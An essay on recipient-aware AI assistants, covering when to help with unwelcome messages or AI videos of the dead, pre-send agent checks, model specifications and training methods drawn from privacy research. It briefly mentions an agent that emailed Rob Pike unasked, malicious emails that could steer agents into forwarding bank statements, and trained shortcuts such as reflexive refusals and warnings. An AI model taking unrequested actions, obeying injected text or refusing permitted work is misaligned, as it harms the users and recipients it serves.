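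An assistant can avoid much of the insult by talking about the recipient rather than the user's motives. For example, it can give a fan useful information by saying "She has asked people not to send her these" instead of implying suspicion by asking "Why do you want this?" This works less well for people who have been blocked, because any mention of the block suggests suspicion. Askell and colleagues accept that some tasks are fine even if most people who request them have bad motives, because the possible harm is low. A plain message about an infection probably belongs in that category, so the assistant should write it.

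### Inferences about people will be wrong or biased

Statistical discrimination means treating people less favourably because of statistics about a group they belong to. Douglas lists reasons why some philosophers think it wrong even when the statistics are accurate. They argue that it fails to treat people as individuals, makes innocent people suffer for what others in the group have done, and gives them no chance to prove the generalisation wrong. Douglas has no firm view on whether it is wrong. An assistant would discriminate in this way if it were warier of every man who writes to a former girlfriend than of every woman who writes to a former boyfriend.

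The danger is real because models' moral judgments can depend on who is asking. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) found this in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with jokes, models similarly judged the speaker partly by social labels.

The solution is to rely on evidence about the individual. When Anna's estranged brother Daniel writes to the family telling them to stop contacting him, his letter is evidence about him, not about estranged sons in general. An assistant that raises the letter with Anna, instead of refusing without giving a reason, also gives her a chance to correct the assistant, perhaps by explaining that Daniel rang last week and asked for the video.

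An assistant that relies on such evidence gives up most guesses about recipients the user hasn't described, at least as reasons to refuse. But an assistant that ignores recipients is also guessing. It assumes, in effect, that everyone will react as most people would, and that guess is wrong about Clara.

### People have a right to send unwelcome messages

People are often entitled to say things that others don't want to hear, and this objection limits the argument most. American law protects much painful speech, such as the picket near Matthew Snyder's funeral, but only from the state. An assistant that declines to write a letter doesn't stop the user from sending one, and a friend could decline too.

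This reply is weaker when someone depends on the assistant. A man who has lost much of his language after a stroke, or a woman writing to a landlord in her third language, may have no other practical way to write a letter. If every assistant refused, the companies that make them would come close to deciding what these people could say. It is therefore better to accept that people may send unwelcome messages and ask when the reason for sending one is good enough. The invented cases below test this approach.

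Nadia wants to write to the stepfather who abused her as a child, telling him what he did and that she has gone to the police. The letter will upset him, and she may hope that it does. The assistant should help, because he has no right to be spared an accurate account of his conduct. If the assistant raises any concern, it should be about her safety, since he might retaliate. An abuser could tell a similar story to get help writing to his victim, but he might reveal the lie by asking for a letter that demands a meeting, whereas Nadia's letter demands nothing.

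Suppose a woman whose street has flooded three times asks an assistant to help her write a letter telling the head of the council's drainage department that he is incompetent. His annoyance is a very weak reason to change or refuse the letter, because dealing with complaints is part of his job. It would be a stronger reason if she wanted to send the letter to his daughter's school, where nobody can do anything about the flooding.

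A letter ending a ten-year relationship may hurt its recipient more than any AI video. But nobody has to stay with a partner to spare them pain, and a clear letter may be kinder than months of evasion. The assistant should help write the letter without asking whether the user is sure. If the user also wants to include everything his friends have said against his partner, the assistant could point out that this will hurt her without making the decision clearer.

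A father whose son died in a school shooting wants to send a state senator a video in which an AI version of the boy asks for stricter gun laws. Martinez quotes Zelda Williams criticising the maker of the fake recording for "making a dead man make it more convincing", and the same criticism could apply to the father. The Arizona court that threw out Gabriel Horcasitas's sentence objected to a similar video partly because a relative had invented the victim's words. But the senator isn't sentencing anyone, and a voter may appeal to her emotions as well as inform her.

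The senator's discomfort is therefore no reason to refuse the father. The assistant should help him and make it clear in the video that the words are his. If he learned that the senator had also lost a child and asked for a version that exploited her grief, he would be asking for the kind of personally targeted political manipulation OpenAI forbids.

Finally, suppose a teenager has drowned in a public swimming pool, and a reporter wants to ask the parents whether they saw a lifeguard on duty. The parents may find any message unbearable so soon after the death. But the answer may matter to other families who use the pool, and the parents may want somebody to investigate. The assistant should help the reporter write one short, considerate message that is easy to decline. If the parents decline, the reporter needs a stronger reason than before to write again, and the pool's staff may be able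 to answer the question instead.

Distress alone is therefore a poor reason to intervene. In each case it matters more whether the message has a legitimate purpose that depends on reaching this person, and whether it hurts the person more than that purpose requires. These cases are consistent with the third premise, because a legitimate purpose is one justification for causing harm. The fan's bedtime story clip fails even this generous test, because he wants to comfort Zelda Williams and she has already said she doesn't want such videos.

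### Simpler rules

A developer could accept all of this and still prefer a rule that doesn't require judgment about recipients. One option is to judge the content alone. Donaldson calls making AI videos of anybody "creepy loser behaviour". A ban on AI videos of dead people would have covered every clip that fans sent to Zelda Williams, but it would also have denied Stacey Wales the video of her brother that she said helped her heal. A narrower ban on sexual, violent and insulting content would permit memorials, but it would also permit the bedtime story clip. Both bans are easy for users to predict and require no private information about recipients, and a troll can't evade them by hiding where a video will go.

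Another option is to require the subject's consent, or the family's if the subject is dead. This would have worked well for Robin Williams, who had objected to such uses. His children are also united, and said they wanted his revived social media accounts to be a safe place (Santos, 2026, *Los hijos de Robin Williams reactivan sus redes sociales*).

In other families, relatives disagree. Clara's father, Martin, left no instructions. His son Ben wants a video of him and Clara doesn't, so a company would have to choose whose consent counts. The subject's consent also doesn't protect recipients. Henry, who was dying, built a chatbot of himself for children who had never asked for one. And consent is irrelevant to a flashing GIF that depicts nobody.

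The remaining option is to wait for a complaint and then remove the content or suspend the sender. Nobody has to predict the recipient's reaction, because she can report it. This is fair to senders and well suited to repeated harassment, but it can't stop the first video from reaching her.

The table compares these options in three situations involving Zelda Williams. It assumes that every tool the senders use follows the rule in question.

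| Approach | A fan says the clip is for her | A troll hides that a friendly clip is for her | Someone shows her a fake made for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI videos of the dead | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Ban on sexual, violent or insulting content | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Consent of the subject or family | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Enforcement after delivery | Acts after she has seen it | Acts after she has seen it | Acts after she has seen it |
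| Recipient-aware judgment | Can warn the fan or decline | Misses it | Misses it |

A consent rule would have protected Zelda Williams better than recipient-aware judgment in all three situations. Recipient-aware judgment adds more where the subject has agreed or where there is no subject, as with Henry's children and Kurt Eichenwald. A company could use both, requiring permission from Robin Williams's family for any video of him and still warning Peter before he sends Clara a video of her father.

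## How should a recipient-aware assistant respond, and how could it be trained?

Distress alone rarely justifies a refusal, so an assistant that considers recipients needs other ways to respond. It has at least seven, which it can combine.

| Response | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Help fully | Make the video that Ben asked Anna for | Nothing suggests harm, or the user has a good reason to send something unwelcome |
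| Adapt the tone | Word a late rent notice gently for a tenant whose father has just died | The message has to go, but different wording would hurt less |
| Mention how the recipient may take it | Tell Peter that a video of Martin may upset Clara | The user may not have thought of it |
| Ask about the recipient | Ask Anna which of Martin's sayings Ben liked | The answer would improve the result |
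| Help with part | Write to a former partner about returning the dog, but leave out the insults | One part serves a purpose and another only hurts |
| Draft but not send | Leave Owen's angry email in his drafts folder | He may feel differently in the morning |
| Decline | Refuse to animate Martin blaming Clara for his death | The user wants to hurt someone, or serious harm is likely |

A question meant to improve the result never leads to a refusal, whatever the user answers, unlike a screening question. A developer can test for this by giving every possible answer. When the assistant already knows something that matters, such as Clara's dislike of pictures, it should say so directly rather than disguise it as a question.

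Even helpful questions take up the user's time. OpenAI tells its assistant to avoid trivial ones and, when a request is unclear, to make a safe guess where it can and state its assumptions. The assistant could make Ben's video straight away and add that it assumed he would prefer Martin's real voice.

### Matching the response to the risk

The right response depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and on how much the response would harm a user who didn't need it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a painful video does 100 units of harm. An unnecessary refusal does 50, because the user loses a memorial he wanted, and an unnecessary remark does 1. A refusal always prevents the video's harm, while a remark prevents it half the time because some users ignore it.

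On these figures, a remark is worth making if the probability of harm exceeds about 2%, and refusing is better than remarking only if it exceeds about 49%. If the video flashed and the recipient had epilepsy, the harm might be 10,000 units, and refusing would be better than remarking if the probability exceeded about 1%. Removing the flashes would be better than either.

The calculation ignores what the user loses from a refusal when the content really would have hurt someone. A fan loses little, because he wanted to please the recipient and would have failed. But Nadia's letter to the stepfather who abused her will almost certainly upset him, and she would lose a great deal if the assistant refused to help. The figures therefore apply only when the user has no legitimate purpose that requires upsetting the recipient.

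### Three requests for a video of a dead parent

Anna writes, "My brother Ben has asked me for a video of our dad for the anniversary of his death. Can you make one from these clips?" The assistant makes it and replies, "Here it is, about thirty seconds long. I kept your dad's own voice from the kitchen clip, and I can add music if you'd like." It doesn't warn her that the video may bring up difficult feelings, because she and Ben already know that.

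A fan writes, "Zelda Williams must miss her dad so much. Make a video of him singing 'Happy Birthday' that I can send her." The assistant replies, "That's a kind thought, but she has publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him, so I think it would hurt her. I could help you write a post for other fans about your favourite film of his." If the fan insists that this video will be different, the assistant can decline.

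Peter writes to an assistant about his niece: "Clara can't bear to look at pictures of her dad. Make one of him saying she let him down. I want it to hurt." The assistant replies, "I won't make that, because you've told me it's meant to hurt her. If something happened between you, I can help you tell her about it in your own words." A letter from Peter might upset Clara too, but it would be his own complaint, and she could answer it.

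### What an agent should check before it sends anything

An agent should first check that the user has asked it to send a message. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, OpenAI allows the assistant to suggest ways of approaching the colleague, but "in no circumstances" to message the colleague on its own initiative. The AI Village agent that emailed Rob Pike had only a general goal of being kind, and nobody had asked it to write to him.

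In September 2025, OpenAI added a requirement that an agent and its user agree on a "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's sample scope record has fields for permitted tools, a time limit and a maximum cost, but none specifically for recipients. A developer could add one, so that permission to send a video to Ben wouldn't extend to the family's group chat. Any other agent that helped with the task would have to respect the same limit.

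The agent should then check that the address belongs to the right Ben, see who else is copied, and confirm that the attached file is the version Anna approved. It should also recall whether anything it has read for the task included a request for no contact, but it shouldn't search her inbox for one.

It may be unclear how an agent should treat a carer's email about Ruth's dementia. OpenAI's models are supposed to give text from emails and websites no authority by default, so that a malicious email can't make an agent forward bank statements. A model could learn this rule too broadly and disregard the carer's email entirely. That might partly explain why one of Zhou and colleagues' agents was far more likely to make a harmful booking when the warning came from a colleague than when it came from the user. The carer can't cancel Anna's instruction, but her email is still evidence about Ruth.

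OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm every trivial step get used to approving everything. An agent should therefore ask only once, just before sending, and the question should name the recipient and mention anything unusual, such as "Send this to Ruth now? Her carer wrote on Monday that she sometimes forgets Martin has died." The agent can also schedule the email for an hour later to give Anna time to cancel.

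### Writing the rule into a specification

A developer has to describe this behaviour before training a model to do it. A model specification might include this rule: "When the user says who will receive the content, consider how it would affect that person. Tell the user about any serious harm they may have overlooked. Decline if the user wants to hurt the recipient."

OpenAI wants its rules to be precise enough that one person can write an answer to a realistic request and another can tell whether it follows the rule. By that standard, "the recipient has asked not to receive this" is clear, but "serious harm he may have overlooked" is too vague on its own. Examples can make vague wording clearer, and OpenAI uses only a few, placed near difficult boundaries. For Peter's original, well-meant request, the example of a good reply would mention that Clara avoids pictures of her father and suggest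 a letter of memories. The examples should also include two bad replies, one that makes the video without comment and one that refuses and lectures him about grief. If they included only the first, a model might learn that more caution is always better.

The developer also has to decide who can override the rule. Context can override a guideline, OpenAI's lowest level of authority, so that level suits the assistant's remark. If Anna writes, "I know he'll cry, he asked me for it," the assistant has no reason to comment. The rule against helping someone who wants to hurt a recipient needs a higher level of authority, because otherwise Peter could override it just by insisting.

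Once the rule exists, the developer can also test how well models follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that do this for OpenAI's specification.

### Training a model to reason over the rule

A specification has no effect until the developer uses it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the specification's text and how to reason about it before answering.

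1. The developer trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model requests together with the relevant rules and collects answers in which the model's reasoning refers to them. A second model that has the rules scores the answers, and the developer discards the bad ones.
3. It deletes the rules from the requests and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the rules unprompted.
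4. It applies reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and becomes more likely to produce those that score well. The scores come from a reward model that has the rules.

In the second step, the model might see Peter's request along with the rule about recipients. It could reason that Peter wants to comfort Clara, that he has mentioned she avoids pictures, and that he may not have connected the two. After the third step, it should reason similarly without seeing the rule.

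OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its o-series models and reports that o1 became better at both refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones that look suspicious. Nobody has to write example answers by hand, so a developer could easily cover thousands of different recipients. But models would then make all the judgments about what hurts people. OpenAI also acknowledges that the method doesn't fully prevent models from learning the right answers for the wrong reasons.

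### Learning from preferences

In an older method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces many of those people with a model that compares answers using written principles. According to OpenAI, these methods use the principles only to produce labels, so the model in training must infer the standard from examples.

Raters' preferences could easily favour the user over the recipient. Someone comparing two replies to Peter may imagine being Peter and prefer the reply with a finished video, because nobody in the comparison represents Clara. A developer could ask bereaved people to imagine receiving the video, while other raters judge how well the reply serves Peter.

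Another difficulty is that the two answers being compared are often almost equally good. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, however narrow the preference. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation, proposes multiplying the push against the rejected answer by the gap between the two answers' reward scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two considerate versions of a rent notice scored 0.8 and 0.75, training would barely push against the lower-scoring one. The change raised one small model's win rate on a benchmark of technical questions from 45.5% to 59.2%, but the dissertation didn't test it on anything like the rent notice.

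### Rewarding appropriate disclosure

The experiments closest to training for recipients concern private information. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models to include what a task requires and leave out what the recipient shouldn't have. They trained on 590 of the 729 examples that GPT-4 wrote for them. In a typical task, an agent booking a medical treatment should pass on the patient's name and doctor's referral, but not her full insurance details.

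The model first reasons about each piece of information and then writes its message. A program searches the message for keywords and calculates a reward:

*Reward = (share of required items included) − (share of restricted items included)*

A message with three of four required items and one of two restricted items scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A perfect message scores 1. Withholding everything and including everything both score 0, so the scoring rewards neither habit. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

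After training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 included every required item and no restricted one in 48.4% of test messages, up from 29.7%. A Mistral model of similar size improved from 24.5% to 73.4%. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a benchmark the models hadn't trained on. There, training reduced the share of Qwen's helpful answers that leaked private information from 52.4% to 33.9%. Instructing the untrained model to reason about privacy norms reduced that share only to 45.7%. Training barely changed Qwen's average helpfulness.

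Lan and colleagues' reward is easy to check but crude. A program searching for "epilepsy" would miss "her seizures". The reward would be even less suitable for Clara, who would be hurt by any picture of her father rather than by a particular word in the video.

### Putting human judgments into the reward

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) replaced the keywords with people's opinions. They had models generate scenarios in which an agent sends a message or takes another action, and kept 1,350 in which at least one of two responses appeared to leak something private. They then collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people. The annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, chose the better response and explained why.

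Annotators agreed moderately well about leaks, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.56. Kappa for omissions was only 0.12, although pairs of annotators gave the same answer 76% of the time. Omissions were fairly rare, which lowers kappa, and annotators hadn't seen all the material available to the agent.

During training, the model writes four responses to each scenario. A judge model reads what people wrote about the two original responses, then compares every pair of the new ones. Each new response's reward is its average margin over the other three. Tamber and colleagues also deduct up to four points from responses shorter than half the average length of the originals, so that the model can't avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

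They compared this reward with Lan and colleagues' keywords and with a reward model trained on the human labels. The table shows results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model, on 200 test scenarios.

| Training | Leaks something private | Omits something needed | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
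| Judge that reads people's comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Training with the trained reward model reduced leaks the most, but the resulting model omitted more information. Tamber and colleagues had trained the reward model to predict leaks and overall preferences, but not omissions, because they had too few examples of omissions. Similarly, a developer who rewarded a model for sparing recipients, but didn't penalise needless warnings, would probably get more of those warnings.

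The judge started as the same small model it was training, and without people's comments it judged so poorly that training made the model worse. The difference these comments made is encouraging for recipients, because a bereaved annotator could write "I'd like to see him, but not saying things he never said", and a judge could apply that to responses she had never read. The results are modest, though. GPT-5.5, which Tamber and colleagues did not specially train, avoided both errors in 63.2% of scenarios, and in 70.7% when they instructed it to protect privacy.

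### Safe completions and the recipient

OpenAI's main safety training since GPT-5 focuses on what the answer contains. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why, using two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's older o3 model answered the request that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one, although the details were equally dangerous.

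They therefore train a model to choose between answering directly, giving only safe, general guidance, and refusing while offering an alternative. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how helpful the response is and another scores how well it follows the safety policy, each from 0 to 1. The final reward is the product of the two scores, so a seriously unsafe answer gets zero even if it is helpful, and a safe but useless one gets close to zero. Human reviewers compared a model trained this way with an otherwise similar one trained to refuse. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

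Judging the output alone works less well when the harm depends on the recipient, since Ben's video and Clara's could be the same file. But Yuan and colleagues' reward models are also given the request, so they could score the two differently if the safety policy covered recipients. The policy already covers intent, since the model should refuse even general information to someone who clearly says he wants to do harm.

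The method also rewards indirect help, meaning alternatives that serve the user's underlying goals. Suppose the policy did cover recipients and Peter asked for his comforting video. Making the video without comment might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety (these numbers are invented), which multiply to 0.3. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, or 0.1 overall. Explaining the problem and offering a letter of memories might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, or 0.7 overall, so the model would learn to respond that way.

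But giving less detail doesn't always help a recipient. A general description of a bomb is less dangerous than exact instructions, but ten seconds of Martin could hurt Clara as much as thirty. The assistant has to offer something different to reduce the harm in a case like Clara's.

### What the training set would contain

A training set would include recipient-swap pairs, unwelcome messages that people have good reason to send, agent tasks that end with a decision about whether to send something, and many ordinary requests that call for no comment. The model shouldn't train on the pairs that developers use to test it. The same kinds of people who label the test pairs could annotate the replies and give their reasons. Lan and colleagues trained on 590 examples and Tamber and colleagues on 1,150, so a first experiment could be small.

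If models write the scenarios, developers have to watch for repetition. All three of Tamber and colleagues' generators produced too many medical stories, so the researchers filtered some out and capped each subject at a quarter of the total. A generator prompted for people who might suffer from a video could easily produce hundreds of grieving daughters. A model trained on those scenarios might learn shortcuts, such as being wary of any request that involves a daughter.

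| Shortcut | Why training might reward it | Examples that would discourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing whenever the user names a relative | Most of the harmful examples involve families | Welcome family videos, and cruel messages to colleagues |
| Adding a warning to every reply | A warning is rarely the worst reply to a harmful request | Ordinary requests where any warning loses points |
| Reacting to words such as "grieving" | They appear mainly in harmful examples | Requests where a neighbour is grieving but the recipient isn't |
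| Always asking a question | A question can't hurt the recipient | Requests that already contain the answer |
| Believing every claim of consent | Most such claims are true | Agent tasks in which the recipient's own email contradicts the user |

Instructions alone can produce similar shortcuts. CIMemories, the benchmark for assistants with memories, found that models told to protect privacy tended to share everything or nothing, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026). Models were also inconsistent. GPT-5's rate of inappropriate disclosure was 9.6% after 40 tasks but 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times, because it leaked different details each time. A developer should score several replies to every request, because a model that warns Peter once may not warn him the next time.

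### Enforcing rules outside the model

A developer could also take some decisions away from the model. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) does this for an organisation's documents. A responsible person labels each document with the roles that may receive it. When someone asks the assistant for a document, ordinary software checks that person's role and, for sensitive records, whether they have an authorised relationship with the person the record is about, such as being their doctor. The software refuses unless every check succeeds. The checks don't use the wording of the request, so persuasive wording can't change the result, and the model can't leak a document it hasn't received.

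Thornton and colleagues tried every combination of 24 people and 105 invented clinic documents, and the software followed its policy in all 2,520 cases. The results were worse when language models wrote the labels. Models correctly judged a document's sensitivity 78–86% of the time, but one listed exactly the right roles for only 23% of documents. Labelling the same documents five times changed between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the model and its settings. In a separate test of 214 cases drawn from American medical privacy rulings, the most accurate setup was right 87.8% of the time but allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures the law prohibited. Thornton and colleagues conclude that models can describe a document but shouldn't decide who receives it.

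Similar software could enforce the clearest rules about recipients. If Daniel has told his family to stop contacting him, his address could go on a list of addresses that Anna's agent can't message, however persuasive her reasons. A person would need to be able to authorise exceptions for emergencies, and Anna could still send the message herself.

It is less suited to Clara, who wants to hear from her family but doesn't want pictures of her father. For her, the model could identify Martin in a video, which is the part Thornton and colleagues trust it with, and the software could then apply a rule that Clara had written. This would resemble the American law that let householders refuse a company's mail, except that Clara could refuse one kind of content and still receive the rest. But she would have to know that such a rule was possible, and her family's agents would have to store the rule,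 which reveals something about her grief.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes Lan and colleagues' training as complementary to PrivacyChecker, an outside check that developers can add to an agent as a module. With both, software could block a message to Daniel, while a trained model could warn Peter that his present might upset Clara and, unlike the software, suggest the letter of memories instead.
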